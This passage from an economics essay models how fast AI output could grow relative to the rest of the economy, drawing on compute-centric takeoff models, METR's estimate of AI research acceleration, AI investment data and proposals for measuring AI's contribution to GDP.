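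A shortage of capital holds output back. With the starting parameters, automating every task overnight would raise output by only 31% until people built more machines. Output in the model can therefore rise fairly gradually even when technology changes very suddenly. Korinek and Suh also show that growth eventually stops if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Growth can explode if machines also take over research, which would break the assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate.

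### Why firms don't switch all at once

In these models, firms can replace people as soon as doing so saves money. Real firms have to pay for more than computing, most obviously for checking the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation requires both an AI system that can produce the output cheaply and a person who can verify it affordably. Verification costs most where mistakes take a long time to show. The paper also warns that firms may have an incentive to skip the checks, in which case verification would delay adoption less than it should.

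Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, define AI's cost for each task as the price of computing plus the human time spent on review and correction. By Amdahl's law, if review takes a tenth of the time that each task used to take, output in the worked example can't exceed ten times its starting level, and the yearly doublings soon stop. In their model, computing also becomes more expensive as firms use more of it, so AI again costs more than people for some tasks.

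The change is much less visible when adoption is gradual. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid working hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years, which they consider closer to actual adoption, causes a dip of only a quarter of a percent.

A single task may also pass from people to AI only in part. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model firms that choose how accurate to make an AI system. The cost of accuracy rises steeply as it approaches perfection, so the cheapest choice is often a system that does part of the task and leaves the difficult cases to a person. They applied the model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate the work had to be. In the model, firms that built their own systems would find it worth automating work that accounts for about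 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part.

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the permanent outcome. That seems too strong if costs keep falling, because a firm that stops at 90% accuracy this year may find 99% worthwhile a few years later. They also find that the share worth automating rises sharply when many firms use one system and split its development cost, much as they do with general-purpose AI models. This is better evidence that each task will be automated gradually than that automation will stop partway.

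A shortage of hardware can also delay adoption. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh suppose that a large batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable but needs its own computing hardware. None of that hardware exists at first, so people keep doing the work. Wages fall while the hardware accumulates, then rise again once machines have taken over the whole batch. Society may also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, regardless of what machines cost.

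Most of these obstacles slow the changeover, but a delay can also make it more sudden, as the earlier bottleneck in the last 1% of the work can. If a regulation or a long contract makes a firm wait two years after the cost of AI falls to that of human work, the firm then replaces $100 of human work with $25 of AI work all at once. Total output jumps only if one obstacle holds back a whole industry, since firms that wait for different reasons switch at different times.

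## Research feedback, investment and the growth rate of AI output

The thresholds for the doubling test assume that AI output multiplies by the same factor every year. There is little reason to expect this. AI systems that do AI research can speed up their own improvement, which raises g, while shortages of chips, power stations and money lower it. Revenue at the leading AI companies is only a rough guide to AI output, but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

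### How a changing growth factor affects the doubling test

The algebra of the doubling test still works if AI's growth factor varies. Let g now stand only for the growth of AI output in the year that starts the first one-year doubling, and let G be its total growth over the four years before that. If the remainder grows by 3% a year and total growth is still rising, the economy passes when

g ≤ 2 + 1.25·(1 − 2/G)

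If AI output doubled in each of the previous four years, G is 16 and the limit on g is 3.09. If it grew tenfold in each of those years, the limit is 3.25. The earlier growth of AI output therefore has little effect on the result. Even a forecaster who knew today's growth factor exactly would still have to guess what it will be when AI output is nearly as large as non-AI output.

Suppose AI output takes a year to double at first, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As in the worked example, AI output starts at 0.1 and non-AI output at 100.

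| Year | Growth factor of accelerating AI output | Total growth, AI accelerating | Total growth, AI tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 8.7% | 16% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 28% | 37% |
| 7 | 6.6 | 148% | 78% |

In both economies, AI output overtakes non-AI output after about six and a half years. The accelerating economy changes less during the first five years, then far more suddenly. Its first one-year doubling begins after 5.8 years, when output has grown by only 40% over the previous four years, so it clearly fails the test, which the economy with constant tripling narrowly passes.

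On a logarithmic scale, the accelerating AI curve bends upwards. It would reach infinity in year 10 if the acceleration continued. Something must stop the acceleration before then, and the shape of the takeoff depends on whether that happens before or after AI becomes a large part of the economy.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson tried to estimate the strength of this feedback in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

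Davidson measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from a tenth of the computing, a given amount of computing provides ten times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending, whose effects multiply.

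Davidson then estimates how much effective compute must grow and how fast it will. His best guess is that it must grow by a factor of 10,000, although he considers factors as low as about 10 or as high as about 100 million plausible. To estimate the growth rate, he first assumes that only human investment drives progress. On that assumption, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, but only 2.5-fold later, because developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips. He then adds research feedback.

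| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and production | 5 |
| Median across many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

Feedback therefore more than halves the transition time in the full model. Effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year on average without AI automation and 6.3-fold with it. The median transition time across the simulations is shorter still, partly because a gap of 10,000 is impossible in simulations where full automation is easy, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The transition takes less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth.

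Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, about a tenth of the total, if firms used it wherever it was profitable. If AI output triples every year, AI's share in the additive model rises from 10% to 90% in 4.1 years, a pace similar to that in Davidson's model. However, Davidson's model describes what AI could do and leaves out the delay between developing a system and using it.

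Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. A fast takeoff in capabilities could have a slow impact if regulators held back very capable AI and then admitted it over several decades. The reverse could happen if firms adopted advanced AI more quickly than they adopted its clumsier predecessors. Davidson considers impact more important and harder to forecast.

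Davidson also guesses that a couple of doublings of world output will each happen three or four times as fast as the one before, followed by milder acceleration. This is close to the doubling test's threshold, a ratio of four. He gives more than a 20% chance that one of these ratios exceeds eight. By his account, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about two, which falls well within the test's slow range.

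### When feedback overcomes diminishing returns

AI that improves AI research doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which can cancel the gain from having more researchers. Davidson returned to this problem with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek.

Software is the simplest case. Let S be the quality of AI software and f the fraction of software research that AI can do. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but the next improvement takes more work. With computing held fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to

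S^(λ·f − d)

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to research labour and d measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ·f is greater than d. If we write r for λ/d, the condition becomes f·r > 1. The number r has a practical meaning: a sustained doubling of research effort eventually multiplies the quality of the technology by 2ʳ.

Feedback can also run through chips, general technology and output itself, because a richer economy can buy more computers and other equipment. In slides from April 2025, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, combined these routes into one condition. With their estimates, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

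0.5·f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5·f(chip research) > 1

Each f is the fraction of labour tasks that AI has automated in that activity. Chip research has by far the largest weight because its r is about 5, compared with only 0.32 for general technology. Its r is high because chips have improved far more than the research effort behind them has grown.

Fully automating software research and nothing else gives a total of about 1, which is the threshold. Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of it, at 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for some other software. If AI also automates 5% of each of the other activities, the total rises to 1.33. Automating a fifth of chip research alone would be enough to reach the threshold, as would automating 13% of everything. Progress in several areas at once can therefore cause an explosion that none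 of them would cause alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, extends the analysis to any network of research sectors that help each other. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. That condition matters because Jones and Tonetti found that a few essential human tasks could prevent explosive growth.

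The condition alone gives no date and is compatible with a long, gentle acceleration. The 2025 slides also leave out the time it takes to build things and the extra cost of building them quickly. They end with the question of why tractors didn't cause a growth explosion by producing more food, more people and then better tractors. Davidson and colleagues answer that tractors perhaps did contribute to one, that diminishing returns are weaker in software and chips, and that there may be limits their model omits. The possibility of omitted limits is the most worrying of these answers for anyone using the model to forecast.

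Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities for each feedback loop: about a 50% chance that better software could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. This ranking counts against forecasts of a very sudden change, because the loop most likely to continue is also the slowest to build. Producing more chips requires factories, whereas a developer can copy new software onto existing machines in an afternoon.

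### Feedback inside AI and feedback through the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti's explosive economy easily passes the doubling test that an accelerating AI curve failed in the example above, because feedback in their model speeds up the whole economy. The early part of the acceleration therefore appears in total output.

If the whole economy followed the accelerating AI curve, the takeoff would be gradual, with output growing about ninefold in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. If feedback accelerates only an AI sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy, the years of moderate growth have almost no effect on total output. AI output is already growing several-fold a year by the time it is large enough to notice, so the takeoff is abrupt.

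According to a reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI labour may at first concentrate on AI research, so that progress accelerates while AI output is still small. This would take very little AI labour. If 50,000 people do the research that matters for the leading systems, AI that did as much work as another 50,000 would double the research workforce but add only about one worker for every 70,000 employed worldwide.

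Using computers for research also keeps AI output low, because they can't serve customers at the same time. If a company uses 90% of its computing for research and later cuts this to 50%, the computing available to customers rises fivefold without any technical progress. AI output could then rise suddenly to match abilities that had improved smoothly for years.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they plan to use their current models to develop their next ones. They add that the wider economic boost depends on people using the resulting intelligence throughout the economy. Without such use, there would be an explosion in research with very little effect on GDP.

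### METR's evidence on the pace of progress

The best recent evidence on research feedback comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

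The main published measurement uses an index that combines scores on many tests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

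However, the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR's estimate deserves weight because its staff saw that evidence, but the range covers quite different outcomes.

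The speed-up looks more like a steeper slope than a jump. The unreleased models rule out the explanation that one model was unusually good and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. The public models alone would fit that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The change still surprised people who study it closely, including a researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so observers may not notice even gradual progress in time.

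Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reasons backwards from METR's estimate. Part of the progress comes from using more computing, so for total progress to go twice as fast, ideas for using computing better have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test those ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or by a factor of four to nine. After several months of faster progress, the easy ideas run out sooner, which raises the required factor to about ten.

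Cotra describes this estimate as very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of around twelve times. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, the gain is strongly damped, because experiments need computing power and good ideas are running out. This damping reduces the effect of each increase in AI labour but does not necessarily stop the feedback loop, and Cotra warns that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

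### Why capability scores are not output

METR's speed-up can be put straight into the additive model only if AI output keeps pace with capability. In that case, if output had been tripling every year and everything driving it went 1.9 times as fast, it would instead grow by a factor of 3^1.9, or about eight, each year, which means a very fast takeoff. Even a speed-up of 1.1 would raise the factor from 3 to 3.35, just over the limit for passing the doubling test. Output might fall behind capability for several reasons.

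AI test scores don't measure amounts. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares them with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature, but nobody has shown that each extra point on a test is the same improvement. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, and the extra points could be worth a great deal or very little to customers.

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, has a more meaningful unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon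 trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but on this trend that equals only about four months of progress.

The trend is very regular, but a tenfold longer horizon does not imply tenfold output. An AI system that can do a ten-hour task may replace someone who used to split the task into ten one-hour pieces for the AI. This saves the person's time, but the amount of finished work stays the same. Longer horizons mostly expand the range of tasks that AI can do. The value of these tasks depends on what people will pay for each one and how many AI systems there are to do them.

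The tests also favour work that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models. Results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Many jobs combine checkable work with judgement, so they will speed up less than the test scores do.

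Even a real saving of time can overstate the gain in value. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy and that they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher makes five times as many charts because each now takes a minute, the speedup is larger than the gain in value. Measuring speed can also understate the gain, because it misses valuable tasks that nobody could attempt before AI.

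### Capital that firms must build first

AI output depends on data centres, chips and electricity, as well as robots for physical work. A shortage of these can limit output even if the software is perfect. In Davidson's model, if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold, a ceiling similar to the one in Kording and Marinescu's model.

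Building capital quickly also costs more than building it slowly. A company that wants ten data centres at once has to outbid others for electricians, transformers and chips. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, and usually assume that it rises faster than the speed of construction. If the extra cost each year rises with the square of the speed, spreading a project over two years instead of one halves the total extra cost.

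Epoch AI's GATE (2025), a simulation of how AI automation affects the whole economy, includes adjustment costs, which make rapid investment more expensive. The effective compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run AI determines how much of that work it does. Investors look ahead and divide output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. Adjustment costs give them a reason to start building before AI can use everything they build, and to spread the work over several years.

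Adjustment costs delay AI output, because the capital arrives after the technology that makes it worthwhile. They also spread the rise in output over more years, so a jump in technology doesn't produce an equal jump in output. Building this capital adds to GDP, so total growth can pick up before AI output does.

Spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy for long. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter estimate that five companies will invest $1,090 billion in AI infrastructure in 2027. If that investment grew by 50% a year, it would match the 2027 level of all US private fixed investment in about four years. After that, it could keep growing at the same rate only if the economy also grew very quickly or households and other industries gave up a lot.

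### What Wachter and Wachter infer from AI investment

Wachter and Wachter use the investment boom to work out what the people paying for it must believe. They add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Spending, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

One model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, each with its own capital and productivity. Productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps in a boom. If AI capital becomes more productive, companies want proportionally more of it. The amount they build therefore implies how large they think the boom is.

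The calculation starts with 2022. About a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so steady spending of $155 billion would maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies plan to spend $2,452 billion in total. Suppose a boom multiplies the desired stock by b. In the first year, the companies replace a quarter of the old stock and build the extra b − 1 stocks. In the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. In units of the old stock, total spending is

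0.25 + (b − 1) + 3·0.25·b

Setting this equal to 2,452/620 gives b ≈ 2.7. On this reasoning, the companies are acting as if AI productivity had risen 2.7-fold.

The formula places all the new construction in 2024, although most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027. If the companies catch up at the end instead, less of the new capital has time to wear out, and the implied boom is 3.4-fold to 5-fold. A rise in chip prices would have the opposite effect, because part of the extra spending would have bought no extra capital.

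Wachter and Wachter next imagine two more chances of a boom, in 2028 and 2029, each with probability one half. They call the three possible results moderate, transformative and singularity.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Yearly AI output, $ billion | AI share of output | Gain in GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2,040 | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 5,490 | 19% | 20% |
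| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 14,790 | 39% | 58% |

The probabilities illustrate the range. Wachter and Wachter chose one half because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, not because data supported it.

Adding AI output to a constant of about $23.4 trillion in other output reproduces the GDP gains. The scenarios therefore apply the additive model, with AI output rising in jumps instead of along a smooth curve. The total is roughly the size of the US economy, although the five companies sell to the whole world. Compared with the IMF's figure for world output in 2025, the same AI output would be about 2%, 4% and 11% of the total, and the singularity scenario would raise world output by 12% instead of 58%.

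The growth rates in the scenarios are less dramatic than the scenarios' names. Three booms in five years, counting the one already under way, multiply AI productivity by 19.5, an average growth rate of 81% a year. The average in the two-boom scenario is 49%. Even if the AI part of the economy grew at either rate indefinitely, the whole economy would never double in a single year. In the singularity scenario, AI adds an average of 8.3% a year to output during the transition, which would be exceptionally fast for a rich country but is still far short of a one-year doubling.

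Each jump in AI output is spread over time because capital takes time to build. When a boom arrives, AI output rises by 93% at once because existing data centres become more productive. It rises by another 39% the following year, after companies have built the extra capital, which completes the 2.7-fold increase. If construction took longer, the second rise would take several years.

Expectations can undo some of this smoothing. By the model's formula, a company that sees a 50% chance of a boom next year holds about 78% more AI capital than one that sees no chance of a boom. If the boom comes, output jumps further because much of the equipment is already in place, but otherwise the company has overbuilt. In the moderate scenario, AI investment eventually settles at $441 billion a year, well under half of the 2027 estimate. The drop equals about 2.5% of the model's total output, so disappointed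 investors could cause a slump even while AI output was higher than before.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investors may be wrong. Managers seem to expect a 2.7-fold boom, but their companies could all be caught up in the same bubble, as telecommunications firms were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The technology might also not keep improving as it has so far, or each company could be investing sensibly given what its rivals do while they invest too much overall. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat the implied boom as an upper limit on the true gain, and warn that a failure would be "the largest capital misallocation in history". They note that the boom has appeared in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

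I take this warning seriously, but investment is still useful evidence about the shape of the path of AI output. Whatever the companies believe, they needed several years to raise spending from $150 billion to $755 billion, and their new data centres can't produce anything until they are finished.

### Whether software or equipment drives the last stage

The limits on investment matter little at first but a great deal once AI is large. In all of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, the AI sector needs about 86 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If this ratio holds, we can calculate the share of world output that would have to go into AI capital to triple AI output in a year and replace a quarter of the capital stock.

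| AI share at the start of the year | Share of world output needed for AI investment | The same, if software doubles the output of each dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |

For comparison, all US private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP by Wachter and Wachter's figures. If every extra dollar of AI output needs new equipment, tripling AI output is affordable when its share of total output is 1%, very hard at 10%, and close to impossible at 50%. If AI output triples every year, AI's share is about 49% at the start of the first year in which total output doubles. The constant-growth calculation therefore assumes that AI output keeps tripling at the stage where the need for capital would slow it most.

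Research feedback can relax this limit. If better software doubles what each dollar of capital produces in a year, companies can triple AI output by expanding capital by only half. When AI makes up 50% of world output, this expansion takes a quarter of world output, a large but conceivable amount. Even faster software improvement would make the takeoff more abrupt than in the constant-growth sum, particularly if AI labour had already concentrated on research and investors had built ahead of demand.

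If progress instead depends on more chips, power stations and robots, g should fall as AI becomes a large part of the economy, and the takeoff should be more gradual than the sum predicts. METR's evidence supports strong feedback in software research at one company. But it comes from a time when AI output is small, so it can't show whether software gains will still be large enough when AI needs a quarter of the world's output to keep growing.

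## Measuring the AI part of the economy

The additive model starts from a figure for AI output, but national accounts have no separate line for it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates GDP by industry from tables with thousands of product categories. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) points out that these tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade but have no category for AI alone. Forecasters therefore have to decide what to count, and their choice can change the growth factor of AI output about tenfold.

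### Four candidates for the AI curve

A forecaster could plot the revenue of AI companies, their value added, spending on data centres, or the value of everything people produce with AI's help. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives an example in which a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and writes a program that it sells for $100. The AI company's revenue is $25, while the output produced with AI's help is worth $100.

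Value added is a firm's output minus its intermediate inputs, meaning the goods and services it buys from other firms and uses up in production. The AI provider in the example buys nothing, so it adds $25. The software firm adds the other $75. GDP is $100, the price of the finished program. Adding up the two firms' revenues would give $125, counting the $25 for the code generator twice.

Real AI companies buy a lot of computing. If the provider rented $15 of it from a cloud company, its revenue would still be $25, but its value added would be only $10. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes purchased inputs, so these companies' share of value added could be much smaller.

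The value of everything produced with AI's help would be the full $100, including the work of the human programmers. This measure mostly tracks adoption. If every firm used AI to check its spelling, the measure would equal world output, though hardly anything would have changed. It also doesn't suit the additive model, because each firm that adopts AI moves existing output from the remainder to the AI part.

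Value added is the best choice for the model, since the two parts then sum to GDP. However, AI's value added depends on what AI sells for, which can be much less than what it contributes. If competition cuts the price of the code generator to $5 and the program still sells for $100, the AI provider's value added falls from $25 to $5 and the software firm's rises to $95, although the same AI does the same work. Any productivity gain from the tool also ends up in the software firm's profits, and Highfill and colleagues note that statisticians can't identify it separately there.

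### AI services as intermediate inputs

A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, so it counts towards GDP directly. A customer-service program that a telephone company buys and uses for years is investment, which also counts directly. But when a business pays for short-term use of an AI system, statisticians treat the payment as an intermediate input, which counts towards GDP only through the price of whatever the business sells.

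Firms increasingly rent software and computing over the internet. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that these cloud subscriptions can turn what would have been investment into a running cost. Buying servers counts as investment, but renting the same capacity does not, even if the firm uses it in the same way. AI's contribution is therefore spread across the industries that use it.

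Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which official GDP showed only $45 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). They say the gap arises because a semiconductor, for example, enters GDP only when someone buys the finished product. The gap is about half a percent of US GDP. If AI output tripled every year, a starting figure that was wrong by the ratio of $160 billion to $45 billion would shift the additive model's forecast by little more than a year.

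Statisticians can measure an activity that is spread across many industries with a satellite account, which uses the same methods as GDP. They choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each belongs to the activity, and then calculate value added and employment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used such an account to estimate that the digital economy made up 10% of US GDP in 2022. In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora, 2026). *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a similar project at the UK's Office for National Statistics.

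An account like this would give forecasters a better starting value for AI output, but it would not be enough to determine the growth factor, which also depends on prices. Highfill and colleagues expect that statisticians would have to use private data on AI prices until government agencies collect their own.

### Spending on data centres

Investment is easier to observe than AI output. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied are roughly doubling their capital spending in 2026. A forecaster who used this spending as the AI curve would get a growth factor of about 2, but would be measuring investment rather than output.

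Investment in AI data centres pays for chips and buildings, not for AI output. If construction stopped, investment would fall to zero while the existing data centres went on producing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the US buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The buildout is already at about 2.5%. On this projection, investment can't double many more times, so its growth factor would soon approach 1, however quickly AI output was growing.

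The spending figures are also imprecise. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that big technology companies' capital spending includes things unrelated to AI and leaves out much of the capacity they lease from others.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated how much investment in data centres has raised US GDP. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to GDP because it is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. After allowing for higher interest rates and other reactions, Furman estimated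 that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) likewise finds that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted. An effect of a few tenths of a percent is also hard to see in the headline figures. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, after 2.2% in the previous one.

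Furman's estimate may be too low. In *What If?*, a page of simulations with the same model, FRB/US, he warns that the model tends to show small responses, partly because of its limited assumptions. Imports also do not need to be subtracted when estimating the effect on world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. The extra spending of 1.3% of US GDP is about $440 billion, or 0.35% of world output, before any offsetting reactions.

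Neither figure measures AI output. Furman deliberately left out productivity gains from using AI, which he considers small and debatable so far. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

### Korinek and McKelvey's AI island

AI GDP, which treats AI as a separate country, avoids many of these problems. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) describes this country as a hypothetical island that holds all American data centres and AI laboratories. It imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. Its GDP is the value of its final products minus its imports, which corresponds to AI's value added.

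The island also trains new models. Korinek and McKelvey treat this training as investment in "model capital", as national accounts do with research and development. Chips and buildings come from the human economy, so they count as both investment and imports, and the two entries cancel out. A new data centre therefore adds nothing to AI GDP until it starts computing.

Nobody publishes accounts for the AI part of the economy, so Korinek and McKelvey start from its electricity use. For a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to power use. They divide the estimated power use of AI data centres among types of chip, based on each type's power draw and share of the total stock. This gives the hours that each type ran. Multiplying those hours by each type's hourly rental price gives the value of all US AI computing, which was $219 billion in 2025, while the electricity cost only $12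 billion.

They then assume that half the computing trains and develops models and the other half serves users, which is called inference. Data on the real split are extremely limited. They assume that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, based on what is known about profit margins, and that labour for these services costs a tenth as much as the computing. Subtracting imports gives AI GDP:

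| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Labour | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| **Nominal AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year. In 2025, it was similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines and equal to about 0.2% of world output. The estimate includes free chatbots and AI that companies use internally, because it starts from computing instead of sales.

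The assumed split has little effect on the total. By the same method, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $224 billion if only a fifth of the computing served users, and about $277 billion if four fifths did. The growth rate is less certain. Korinek and McKelvey also estimated AI computing worldwide from chip sales, and found that spending on it grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They think the two methods broadly agree after allowing for geography. But the worldwide growth factor for 2024 is 3.9, which is above the additive model's limit of about 3.2 for a slow takeoff, while the US factor of 2.4 is below it.

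### A price index for constant capability

Nominal AI GDP measures spending, but a dollar bought far more AI in 2025 than in 2023. To convert spending into quantity, Korinek and McKelvey need a deflator that follows the price of a fixed level of capability.

For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by test performance and track the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The price of a token at constant capability fell by 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens as the year before. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2). The price of an answer therefore fell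 by about 94% a year.

Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought 16 times as much inference as the year before, so the quantity of inference grew about 39-fold a year. The estimate for training combines a threefold yearly rise in physical computing with better algorithms, which cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. The quantity of training therefore grew almost ninefold a year.

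Averaging the two suggests that AI production grew about 24-fold a year. The assumed split matters here, because the result would have been 15-fold if a fifth of computing had gone to inference and 33-fold if four fifths had. In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) identify better algorithms as the largest source of this growth, ahead of more data centres and better chips.

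Real AI GDP grew even faster, by about 2,600% a year, because the island's imports grew more slowly than its output. With 2023 set at 100, the index reached 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025.

### Two growth factors from the same data

The value of g is therefore about 2.4 when calculated from nominal growth adjusted for general inflation, and about 27 when calculated from quality-adjusted growth. In the additive model, the lower value leads to a slow takeoff and the higher value to an extremely fast one.

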